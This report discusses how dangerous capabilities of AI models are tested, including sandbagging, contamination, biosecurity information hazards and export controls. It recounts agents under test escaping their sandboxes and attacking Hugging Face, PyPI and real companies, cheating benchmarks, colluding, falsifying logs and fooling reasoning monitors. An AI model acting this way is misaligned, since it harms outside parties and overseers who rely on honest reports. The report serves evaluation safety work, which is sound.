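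More help doesn't always raise a model's score. The same prompts lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. With them, Claude Mythos Preview reached memory outside the browser's protective barrier on 27 flaws, compared with 21 without, but completed slightly fewer exploits, 16 compared with 18. To estimate what a model can do, a tester would have to try several set-ups and report the best. One experiment can't easily do this and also compare models fairly, because a fair comparison needs the same set-up for every model. Lee and Brumley use the plain software for their main results for this reason.

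Reflection AI ran its cyber tests in its own general-purpose agent software, which it had not adapted for security work. It acknowledges that better software could raise the scores "materially", but argues that Beam's results drop so steeply on harder tasks that higher scores wouldn't change its overall judgement. That is plausible, but Reflection AI could have checked by adapting the software and rerunning the tests.

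### Several attempts at the same task

A model that usually fails may succeed if it can try again. If it has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, it fails each time with a chance of 1 − *p*. When the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A tester who made only one attempt would probably record a failure.

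The formula fits some published results well. Beam succeeded in 82% of its attempts at the DNA design task, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success in three tries, and Beam solved all ten problems. The formula fits less well when tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4 solved 21 of Jang and colleagues' 25 Linux tasks at least once in five runs, but the formula predicts about 23 from its typical single-run score.

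Testers can greatly overestimate how many tasks a model will solve over repeated attempts if they calculate it from the model's average success rate. Suppose that average is 10%. If the model has a 10% chance on every task, ten attempts at each will solve about 65% of them. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, ten attempts will still solve only 10%. Testers therefore need to repeat each task and look at the results for each one separately.

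Extra attempts help more when something indicates which one worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares models that were told after each submission whether it was correct with models that were not, using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. Later submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The 9-point figure is generous, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right, whether or not the model could have identified which one. An attacker writing an exploit gets this feedback from the target program, while a novice planning laboratory work mostly doesn't.

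### Answers that the model has seen before

Some problems make scores too high. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers are in a model's training data, or within its reach during the test. Suppose a student knows 40% of a geography course and has already seen 30% of the exam questions with their answers:

score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × true ability = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%

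Public question sets are the most likely to be compromised. Some participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues found the questions from Humanity's Last Exam and a few from LAB-Bench posted in full online. The researchers kept LAB-Bench because so few of its questions turned up, and asked participants not to look at the answers. A company that collects web text for training may pick up the same pages without anyone noticing.

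Test-makers can keep questions private, or "held-out". Reflection AI used 50 hacking challenges that Irregular has never published, and argues that a model therefore can't do well by remembering the answers. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. The questions may also leak gradually, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending them to that company.

In cyber, testers can instead use recent flaws. Once a software flaw becomes public, people often publish explanations and working exploits, which may end up in the training data of later models. *Ulysses* (2026), a study of agents that write exploits for web applications, therefore aims to use only flaws that became public after the tested models' training data ends. People report new software flaws all the time, so testers can keep finding new tasks, but each task goes out of date quickly because the next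 generation of models will have training data from after the disclosure. Testers can still use old tasks to check for memorization. If a model does much better on flaws from before its cut-off date than on similar ones from afterwards, memory is probably helping it.

A recent task doesn't help if the model can look up the answer during the test. Reflection AI read the records of its biology agents and found that several, with Beam among the most active, had searched their working environment for files about the grading. None found anything useful, and the searching doesn't seem to explain the results, because one of the three models with perfect scores on the DNA design task had not searched at all. OpenAI's models went much further in the Hugging Face incident, which CSIS describes as an attempt to get hold of test solutions. Testers therefore have to keep answers and grading programs where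 an agent can't reach them.

### Once models pass the expert score

A test is usually called saturated when models score so close to full marks that it no longer separates them. For safety purposes, a test can lose much of its value well before that. Developers once used biology tests to argue that a model knew less than a specialist and so couldn't replace one. Reflection AI compared 13 open-weight models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and all of them beat the expert reference of 31%, although the best scored only 61%. The test can no longer support that argument for any of these models, but beating the expert score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous either.

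Cyber tests vary more. In Irregular's set of challenges, most of the open-weight models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones but only one to six of the 14 hard ones, and just one model solved the single expert-level challenge. The set can still support a claim that those models have limits, but it would presumably be less useful for the best closed models. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 had been less than fully reliable on only one long task, and that it solved this task every time without the low token limit.

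Testers respond by writing harder tasks, as AISI is doing with defended networks, and by moving to trials with people. They also switch to asking whether a new model is more capable than the ones people already have. Reflection AI made this comparison in a small trial in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project. Half used its model Beam, and half used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another company. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points.

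Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this, because every participant had a model and there was no internet-only group for comparison. Nearly everyone scored zero, so the test also can't distinguish between the models, just as a saturated test can't. The zeros are somewhat reassuring about what most novices can do in five hours, but the one high score is a reason to run a larger trial.

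### Models that recognise a test or hold back

These problems are all accidental, but a model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, or deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging.

Reflection AI compared how often Beam wrote that it was in a test during safety tests and during ordinary conversations. The rates were similar, except in tests that tried to trick Beam into breaking its rules. Another model, Inkling 1T, made such comments significantly more often. Reflection AI points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

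To test for sandbagging, researchers gave models a reason to hide what they knew. Beam gave wrong answers often enough for Reflection AI to study the behaviour, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a comparison model, rarely did. A second AI model monitoring Beam's output detected the sandbagging with high accuracy. This is encouraging, but the researchers had set up the situation and knew what to look for. The experiment doesn't establish that Beam holds back in ordinary tests, or that a monitor would catch a model that left no sign of sandbagging in its written reasoning.

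A simple calculation shows how much this possibility matters. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. A model without the skill always scores low, and a model with it scores low 10% of the time because of bad luck or poor elicitation. After a low score, the chance that the model has the skill is

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4%

If models with the skill would score low half the time because some hold back, the probability that a low-scoring model has the skill rises to 18%, so a low score is much weaker evidence of safety.

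Repeating the test reduces the effect of bad luck but not of sandbagging, because whatever leads a model to underperform deliberately is present on every attempt. Testers can look for signs of sandbagging, such as good performance on harmless questions and poor performance on closely related dangerous ones. However, filtering dangerous material out of the training data would produce the same pattern, and the poor performance would then reflect a real and desirable lack of knowledge.

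This weakness affects only low scores, since a model can't fake a working exploit. Developers need low scores to rule out a danger.

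## Testing biology without spreading dangerous knowledge

A biology test is more accurate when it uses realistic questions and a model that doesn't refuse them, but both also make the test more dangerous to keep. The tester ends up with specialist problems and, often, detailed solutions. This material is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread.

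Exam questions about pathogens can reveal dangerous knowledge even without their answers. Specialists who write them concentrate on the points where projects tend to fail, because those questions best separate experts from everyone else. Suppose magicians tested whether language models could explain a particular illusion, using an exam written by its inventor. Most books about magic wouldn't help a rival copy the trick, but a rival could learn where to look from 40 questions about the angle of one mirror and the colour of one curtain, and could learn the trick itself from the answer key.

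### Who sees the dangerous material

Question writers already know the subject, but to write the test they have to pick out what matters from scattered knowledge and collect it in one document. That document could be more useful to a thief than any of its sources.

Adding reviewers makes the answer key more reliable but also increases the number of people who have read it. At least two experts checked every question in WMDP, the public question set by Li and colleagues, and two more judged whether each biology and chemistry question was sensitive. If nobody did two of these jobs, at least five people read each biology question, including its writer.

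Graders see the marking guide and the best answers anyone produced. Testers can use a language model to mark answers and need fewer human graders, but if the model runs on another company's servers, that company also receives the guide and the answers. Running an open-weight model on the tester's own computers avoids this, though it may mark less well.

A model's stored answers can be more dangerous than the test questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites SPIKE-Bench, a test in which researchers scored the risk of protein sequences that language models had written. How readily a model refused did not reliably predict how risky its sequences were. To find out what a model can design, testers therefore have to let it produce designs, and they then have to protect the files. Their notes are sensitive too, because they record how easily the testers got round the model's safeguards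 (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*).

Human trials produce even larger archives. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the 77 people with models each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 65,000 prompts in total over the 37 sessions a typical participant attended. Those conversations were about harmless materials, so they are much safer to keep than a similar archive about a real pathogen. Published material spreads furthest, because nobody can recall a document once strangers have copied it.

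### How WMDP's authors removed sensitive questions

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard and test only the middle one, which is expert knowledge. They don't test general biology because they want models to keep it. They also leave out the most dangerous level, which includes instructions for weapons, and use the questions about expert knowledge as a proxy for it.

To keep the most dangerous level out of the published set, Li and colleagues asked specialists to flag any question they considered sensitive, and immediately removed those questions. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so the team added the second pair of reviewers for those subjects. Outside lawyers then checked the set against US export controls. Li and colleagues also limited what the questions covered. For example, they added nothing on the release of potential pandemic pathogens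 beyond what the historical material contained.

Removing questions always involves a trade-off between two errors. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of sensitive questions and wrongly objects to 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent:

| Rule for removing a question | Sensitive questions that stay in | Harmless questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer objects | 4% | 19% |
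| Both reviewers object | 36% | 1% |

The first rule is clearly better for safety, although it removes nearly a fifth of the test's sound questions. The real share of missed questions would probably be higher than 4%, because reviewers from the same field tend to overlook the same things.

Li and colleagues also used the removed questions to check their proxies. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set, and tested two models on the public and private sets before and after unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model. Unlearning cut scores on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% for one model and from 76.3% to 30.9% for the other, close to guessing. Scores on the private set were similar to those on the public set both before and after unlearning.

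This is good evidence that scores on the public questions are a reliable guide to scores on the removed ones, at least for these two models. But with 122 questions, a score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Both sets came from the same project, and clues in the wording of the answer options may have helped the models on both. The comparison also doesn't test how well either set predicts what someone could do in a laboratory.

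A private question set can also help show whether a developer has gamed the public test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that developers can optimise a model for a benchmark score rather than the underlying ability. A developer could train a model to fail only the published questions and then present it as safe. A large gap between the model's public and private scores would expose this.

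### What secrecy costs

Developers often combine public and private tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* sorts its chemical and biological tests into public ones, private ones on dual-use skills, and private ones on work that corresponds directly to harmful agents or deliberate substitutes for them. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests closest to the real danger. The developer can still publish the scores and compare its model with others, but readers can't check the questions or the answer key.

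This problem affects much of the field. According to *BioTIER* (2026), most frontier companies now run proprietary biosecurity tests. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming often happens in private and produces a short summary that nobody could use to repeat it. Public tests avoid this problem, but they measure knowledge less closely tied to the hazard and end up in training data.

Testers could instead share questions with qualified researchers who apply for them. *BioTIER* notes that little guidance exists on controlled access for verified researchers, since most policies assume that access is either public or private. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes such as AISI run a secure register for human trials. Researchers would deposit their plans there before collecting data, and independent specialists would review the methods. Approved auditors could later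 check whether the researchers had changed their plans to get a more convenient result. Deciding who qualifies would take the institute time and would probably favour large organisations in allied countries, and anyone it approved could leak the material.

An organisation can also split the dangerous knowledge among its staff. Suppose six people each write the questions about one part of a hazardous procedure, and each has a 1% chance of leaking. The chance that some part gets out is about 6%, compared with 1% if one person had written everything, but no single writer can leak the whole procedure. Splitting works well if the parts are useless separately, but badly if one part contains most of the dangerous information. Lewis and colleagues argued that the hardest piece of a project to discover is the most hazardous one to supply, so splitting may do little to protect the most hazardous information.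 Somebody also has to check that the parts fit together, and that person sees all of them.

Governments can test closer to the real danger because they have staff with security clearances and access to classified information. In a podcast by RAND (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes building up capacity at NIST, the US federal standards agency, to test models for national-security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, since no single state can match its expertise, resources and access. But outsiders may learn even less from a government test than from a company's. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions classification, particularly of data on how governments use AI, as one reason the size of the biological risk remains so uncertain.

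### When a test answer counts as an export

Two sets of US export rules can apply to biology tests, even when an American company does all the testing inside the United States.

| | Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce Department | State Department |
| Biological information covered | How to develop, produce or use listed pathogens and toxins | Technical data on agents that someone designed or modified for military use |
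| Sharing with foreign specialists | Often needs no licence for the 43 members of the Australia Group, which works against the spread of chemical and biological weapons | Almost always needs authorisation, even for Britain, Canada and Australia |
| Main exclusions | Published information and fundamental research | Public-domain information and general scientific principles |

The rules also apply to tests within the US, because they cover "deemed exports". If an American tester in California shows controlled information to a British colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Britain. Many leading biosecurity specialists who work with US companies are foreign citizens. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that a first licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests within weeks. A company can wait, restrict the work to US citizens and others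 who count as "US persons", or take the legal risk. It can also apply for a multi-year authorisation, which reduces the delay for later models but not for the first.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives three reasons why models' answers may not fall under the exclusions, even though models learn mostly from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. The ITAR's exclusion covers only information released through certain channels, such as bookshops and public libraries, so some text on the open web may not qualify. And an answer to one user is not a publication. The article describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, on models from four US developers. Using plain requests, the testers got every model to give information that would probably count as controlled military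 data in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. The institute also kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they included biology.

Another rule forbids US citizens anywhere in the world from providing services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that a good-faith test should not count as such a service, but they want the Commerce Department to confirm this, because a researcher who has gotten a model to describe something dangerous may not want to rely on a lawyer's interpretation.

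It is hard to judge how much testing these rules have prevented. Neither article reports a penalty against a tester, and the two are not independent, since Khawam and Schnabel both work at the Law Reform Institute. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", although companies have other reasons to want looser rules. The EAR often requires no licence for colleagues from allied countries, so the narrower category of military information probably causes the most serious difficulty. The rules may also encourage some testing. As Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, a developer could be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users, so it has a reason to check what controlled information the model can provide.

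Companies can reduce the risk with a technology control plan, which universities and defence contractors already use. It includes staff screening, training, restricted access and detailed logs of what people ask internal models. The logs help prove the company followed the rules, but they are also another store of dangerous answers.

Other laws matter less for written tests. The US select-agent rules control who may hold, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, so they don't apply to someone who only writes questions about them. Classification rules mostly affect testers who work for a government or use its secrets. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons development, or publish the results, could inadvertently breach national-security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.

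### Whether testers have legal protection

Developers' own terms may also forbid outside testers from doing this work. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that company policies don't let researchers bypass the main chatbots' safeguards, even to assess threats to national security. Researchers who do so could lose access or face legal action. People who look for flaws in ordinary software are better protected, including by companies' voluntary promises and by the US Justice Department.

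In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a similar "safe harbour" for AI testing, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) made the case for it. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* describes a voluntary framework from HackerOne, a company that helps organisations work with outside security researchers. Under the framework, an AI company agrees to protect researchers who follow the rules. This would remove one obstacle, but a company can waive only its own legal claims, so it can't exempt a biologist from export controls.

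Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask the government for an exception that would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists from low-risk countries without a separate licence each time, provided that they screen staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. OpenAI went further and requested general authorisations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. As of late 2026, neither agency appears to have adopted such an exception.

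Bills in Congress address related problems. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 proposal to create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and to review the government's existing biosecurity powers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* reports on the Frontier Act, which would require leading companies to embed independent evaluators. These evaluators could see material that a company would never send out, but embedding them wouldn't settle the export question if some were foreign citizens.

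### How researchers keep human trials safe

Laboratory trials have to protect the participants from accidents and everyone else from what the participants learn. An independent ethics board approved Hong and colleagues' Active Site trial. The participants were all adults, gave written consent and could leave without losing pay for time already worked. They worked in a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four containment levels, and had to complete safety training online and in person before they began.

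Ethics boards are less well suited to protecting the public. Under US federal research rules, they should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, which are the main concern with an uplift trial. Active Site therefore also had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised their release. The board was not entirely independent, because the Frontier Model Forum had a seat on it.

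Participants had to be available, inexperienced, able to read safety instructions in English and willing to follow the rules. The listed criteria did not cover motives. That seems acceptable for skills that universities teach to thousands of students, but a trial closer to real weapons would need background checks like those in OpenAI's written study. Vetting takes time and narrows the sample, and people who pass it may differ from the attackers they are meant to represent.

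The researchers taught safety and the general use of language models but no laboratory methods. This made the trial more realistic and kept staff from passing on technical skills. Participants could use the models only on study devices and during supervised sessions. The trial still spread some dual-use skill, since more than half of each group learned to grow human cells. A practical university course does roughly the same, and the evidence from the trial seems to justify spreading this much skill.

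The most important protection is to test models on harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives making medicines and growing low-risk bacteria as examples. A stand-in is useful only if success at it predicts success at the dangerous task, and nobody can ethically run the dangerous task to check. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how similar tasks are, then testing whether performance on one harmless task predicts performance on another. They give an example threshold of R² > 0.25, meaning the first task accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in scores on the second.

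A magician could use the same method to check whether skill at card tricks predicts skill at coin tricks. An R² of 0.25, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5, is a fairly weak link, so many people who were good at one would be mediocre at the other. Even if the link between harmless tasks were much stronger, testers would still have to assume that the harmless task predicts the dangerous one.

### Whether to publish uplift results

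The best reason to publish results is that other people have to act on them. Lawmakers need to know whether models help novices before they decide what to require of developers, and a developer's assurance about its own product is weak evidence. Publication also lets critics find mistakes. For example, Walsh could object that RAND's trial had tested only planning, since RAND had described what its teams did.

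The case against publication is that attackers can read the results too. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that important evidence is unlikely to become public, partly because of confidentiality agreements and partly because it could draw attention to more promising routes to a weapon. Novices can try the models themselves but can't easily tell good answers from bad ones, and a trial with expert graders would do that for them. A detailed positive result might reveal which model gives reliable advice and which step it helps with. It could also persuade someone to attempt an attack they would otherwise have thought hopeless.

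Deciding case by case whether to release results can bias the public record, because reassuring results are easier to release. Suppose researchers run ten trials, and half of them find a large effect. If advisory boards withhold three of those five, only two of the seven published trials, or 29%, show a large effect. Registering every trial in advance would show outsiders that some results were missing and let them guess why.

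A sensible compromise is to publish who took part, what the control group could use, how large the effect was and how uncertain the estimate is, while withholding dangerous questions, answers and results for individual steps. Reviewers with access to an unredacted report can then check the rest. When the tasks are harmless, researchers can release much more. Hong and colleagues described their tasks and pass marks in detail and reported where the models had given bad advice, so others could repeat the trial with newer models.

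## Testing hacking ability without harming real systems

In a biology test, a model can write a dangerous answer but can't act on it, so testers mainly have to protect files. In a cyber test, the model has a command line and instructions to break into something. If it can reach the internet, it can attack a real company with the same commands it would use on a simulated one, before anyone has read them. Testers add to the danger when they try to bring out a model's full ability, because they turn off safeguards, let the model use a lot of computing power and repeat each task many times.

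In 2026, agents attacked real targets during evaluations by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* also lists an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model among those that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on *ExploitGym*, the exploit-writing benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems to exchange more than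 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The 700 agents were a small share of all those launched but more than half of those that used the board. Over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined the attack once it was under way.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity, which they linked to Hugging Face the next day. The company says the events did not affect its customers' data.

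The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. They had already used the benchmark's public code to work out how to produce the flags. They had also read in the paper about a second check, which tested whether an exploit used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that check was scored. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the second check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

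Tasks that seemed impossible made this worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment for the work and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

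### An open connection at Anthropic and a deliberate one at AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

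In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

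The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's search also missed a case from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. Anthropic found that case in August while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If incidents occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in 10,000 runs would be

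1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 = 35%

A failure that is rare in a single run can become likely over a large testing programme. The actual risk was less evenly spread, because four of the six runs used the same badly configured task.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

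In the most serious action, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that vigilant people, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
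|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Extent | About 700 agents | 7 runs in 4 incidents | 10 of 122 runs |
| How the tester found out | Security alert | Search of old transcripts | Security alert |
| Outside systems entered | Hugging Face's | Those of several organisations | No successful serious attack found |

### How much the set-up explains

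Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The models had received false information about their environment, and the exercise required them to attack something.

Anthropic changed its assessment in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from different points in the PyPI incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its behavior. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote.

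Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident. The internal research model had stopped without prompting, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been chance.

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published further findings on the open-source attack. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models tested under similar conditions. This large difference is good evidence that the model mattered as well as the set-up, but it doesn't show how often a fresh run would reach that point. Mythos 5 continued the attack even after researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

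AISI's set-up also contributed, because faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But agents sometimes did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

At OpenAI, some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised but took part anyway, while others refused. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during *ExploitGym* could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Testers can't simply adopt that set-up, because an attacker might not use it.

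A better set-up would have prevented most of this harm, and a set-up is quicker to fix than a model's behaviour. However, the replays are a strong reason to build test environments that stay safe even if the agent ignores its instructions.

### What a safe test environment has to guarantee

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices the company now asks of every outside organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model. Before each evaluation, the tester verifies this and has the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision and with no internet access.

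Agents need to be isolated from one another and from shared services, as well as from the internet. OpenAI's agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. OpenAI is now building its systems so that no single compromised component gives an agent access to the internet or other internal networks.

Anthropic wants the keys that give access to the model kept outside the test environment. Any password inside the environment should preferably be fake, or expire quickly and give access to nothing else, so that an agent can't use it elsewhere.

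Testers should tell the agent which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second can turn out to be false. An agent told that it has no internet access may treat a real website as part of the exercise. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, and giving agents an easy way to report a broken task and stop would help. OpenAI is adding training that rewards models for reporting broken tasks and stopping.

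Testers need to monitor agents during the run. OpenAI had an effective system for reading models' written reasoning but was not using it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Testers also need to keep records where agents can't change them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

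When something goes wrong, someone must be able to stop every run quickly. AISI stopped all of its runs within an hour of its alert. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, so an automatic stop is safer. Anthropic has built one that blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person.

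Several protections reduce the risk most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose isolation fails in one run in 1,000 and a monitor misses one escape in 20. If those failures are independent, an agent will escape unnoticed in one run in 20,000. But Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the PyPI incident. The monitor accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation because the model had repeated it so often. A monitor that only watches network traffic would not have this weakness.

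### Pauses and the tests that followed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search. By the end of August it had resumed internal and external evaluations under the new practices. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening internet controls, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

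OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it has tools in training or evaluation. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial search of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Governments have also started to publish advice, such as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*.

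Set-up errors have continued. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. This made the test easier, but AISI had run every evaluation without internet access, so the mistake was much less dangerous than the one in Anthropic's tests.

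Better isolation may not be enough as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws, which testers can't check for in advance.

### What a test loses without the internet

Real attackers use the internet to download tools and read about their targets, so an offline test may understate what a model could do for them. The developer might then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI allowed internet access for this reason. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI developers and security companies are also reconsidering how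 they test.

Testers could instead copy useful tools and documents into the sealed environment. This works well if they can predict what an agent will need, which becomes harder as agents find unexpected methods. They could also allow connections to a short list of websites, but an agent could still affect other people through a site that accepts uploads or comments. OpenAI's package service was a limited connection of this kind, and agents used it to get out of the sealed environment. Anthropic's practices allow internet access only in certain cases, after the company and the tester have considered whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

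Offline tests can still be informative. Two OpenAI models completed Zero Energy in every uninterrupted run, while an older one failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the simulated network has no cloud identity services, real users or accumulated old equipment, and that most organisations' networks are very different. The results are therefore weak evidence about attacks that go through a cloud provider. Testers could build imitations of cloud services, but these would take a lot of work and might leave out the flaws that matter.

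Realistic details can be dangerous even when a test isn't deliberately connected to real systems. Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company because the test's designers had chosen a name that belonged to a real website. Using internet addresses reserved for examples and testing would avoid such mistakes, but it would also give the model a strong hint that it is in a test, which might change its behaviour. That seems acceptable when testing hacking skill, but it would make a test of whether a model respects limits much less convincing.

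### New flaws, working exploits and published tasks

An agent may find an unreported software flaw even when its task is about something else. Security researchers usually tell the maintainer privately and publish the details only after the flaw is fixed or an agreed deadline passes, often 90 days. Agents exploited one unreported flaw in JFrog's package software on 26 June, and OpenAI had privately notified the company by 8 July.

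OpenAI had opened its investigation only on 5 July, after the agents' activity made the service fail. Testers can report only the discoveries they notice, so disclosure also depends on monitoring. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a test with thousands of agents might produce more reports than they can check, so testers should confirm each flaw before reporting it. Governments' intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use, which could make it harder for a government tester to persuade companies that it will report everything it finds.

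Working exploits are dangerous to store, including those for old flaws that many people haven't fixed. A tester can often keep the score and a short description, then encrypt or delete the exploit, though deleting it makes the result harder for others to verify.

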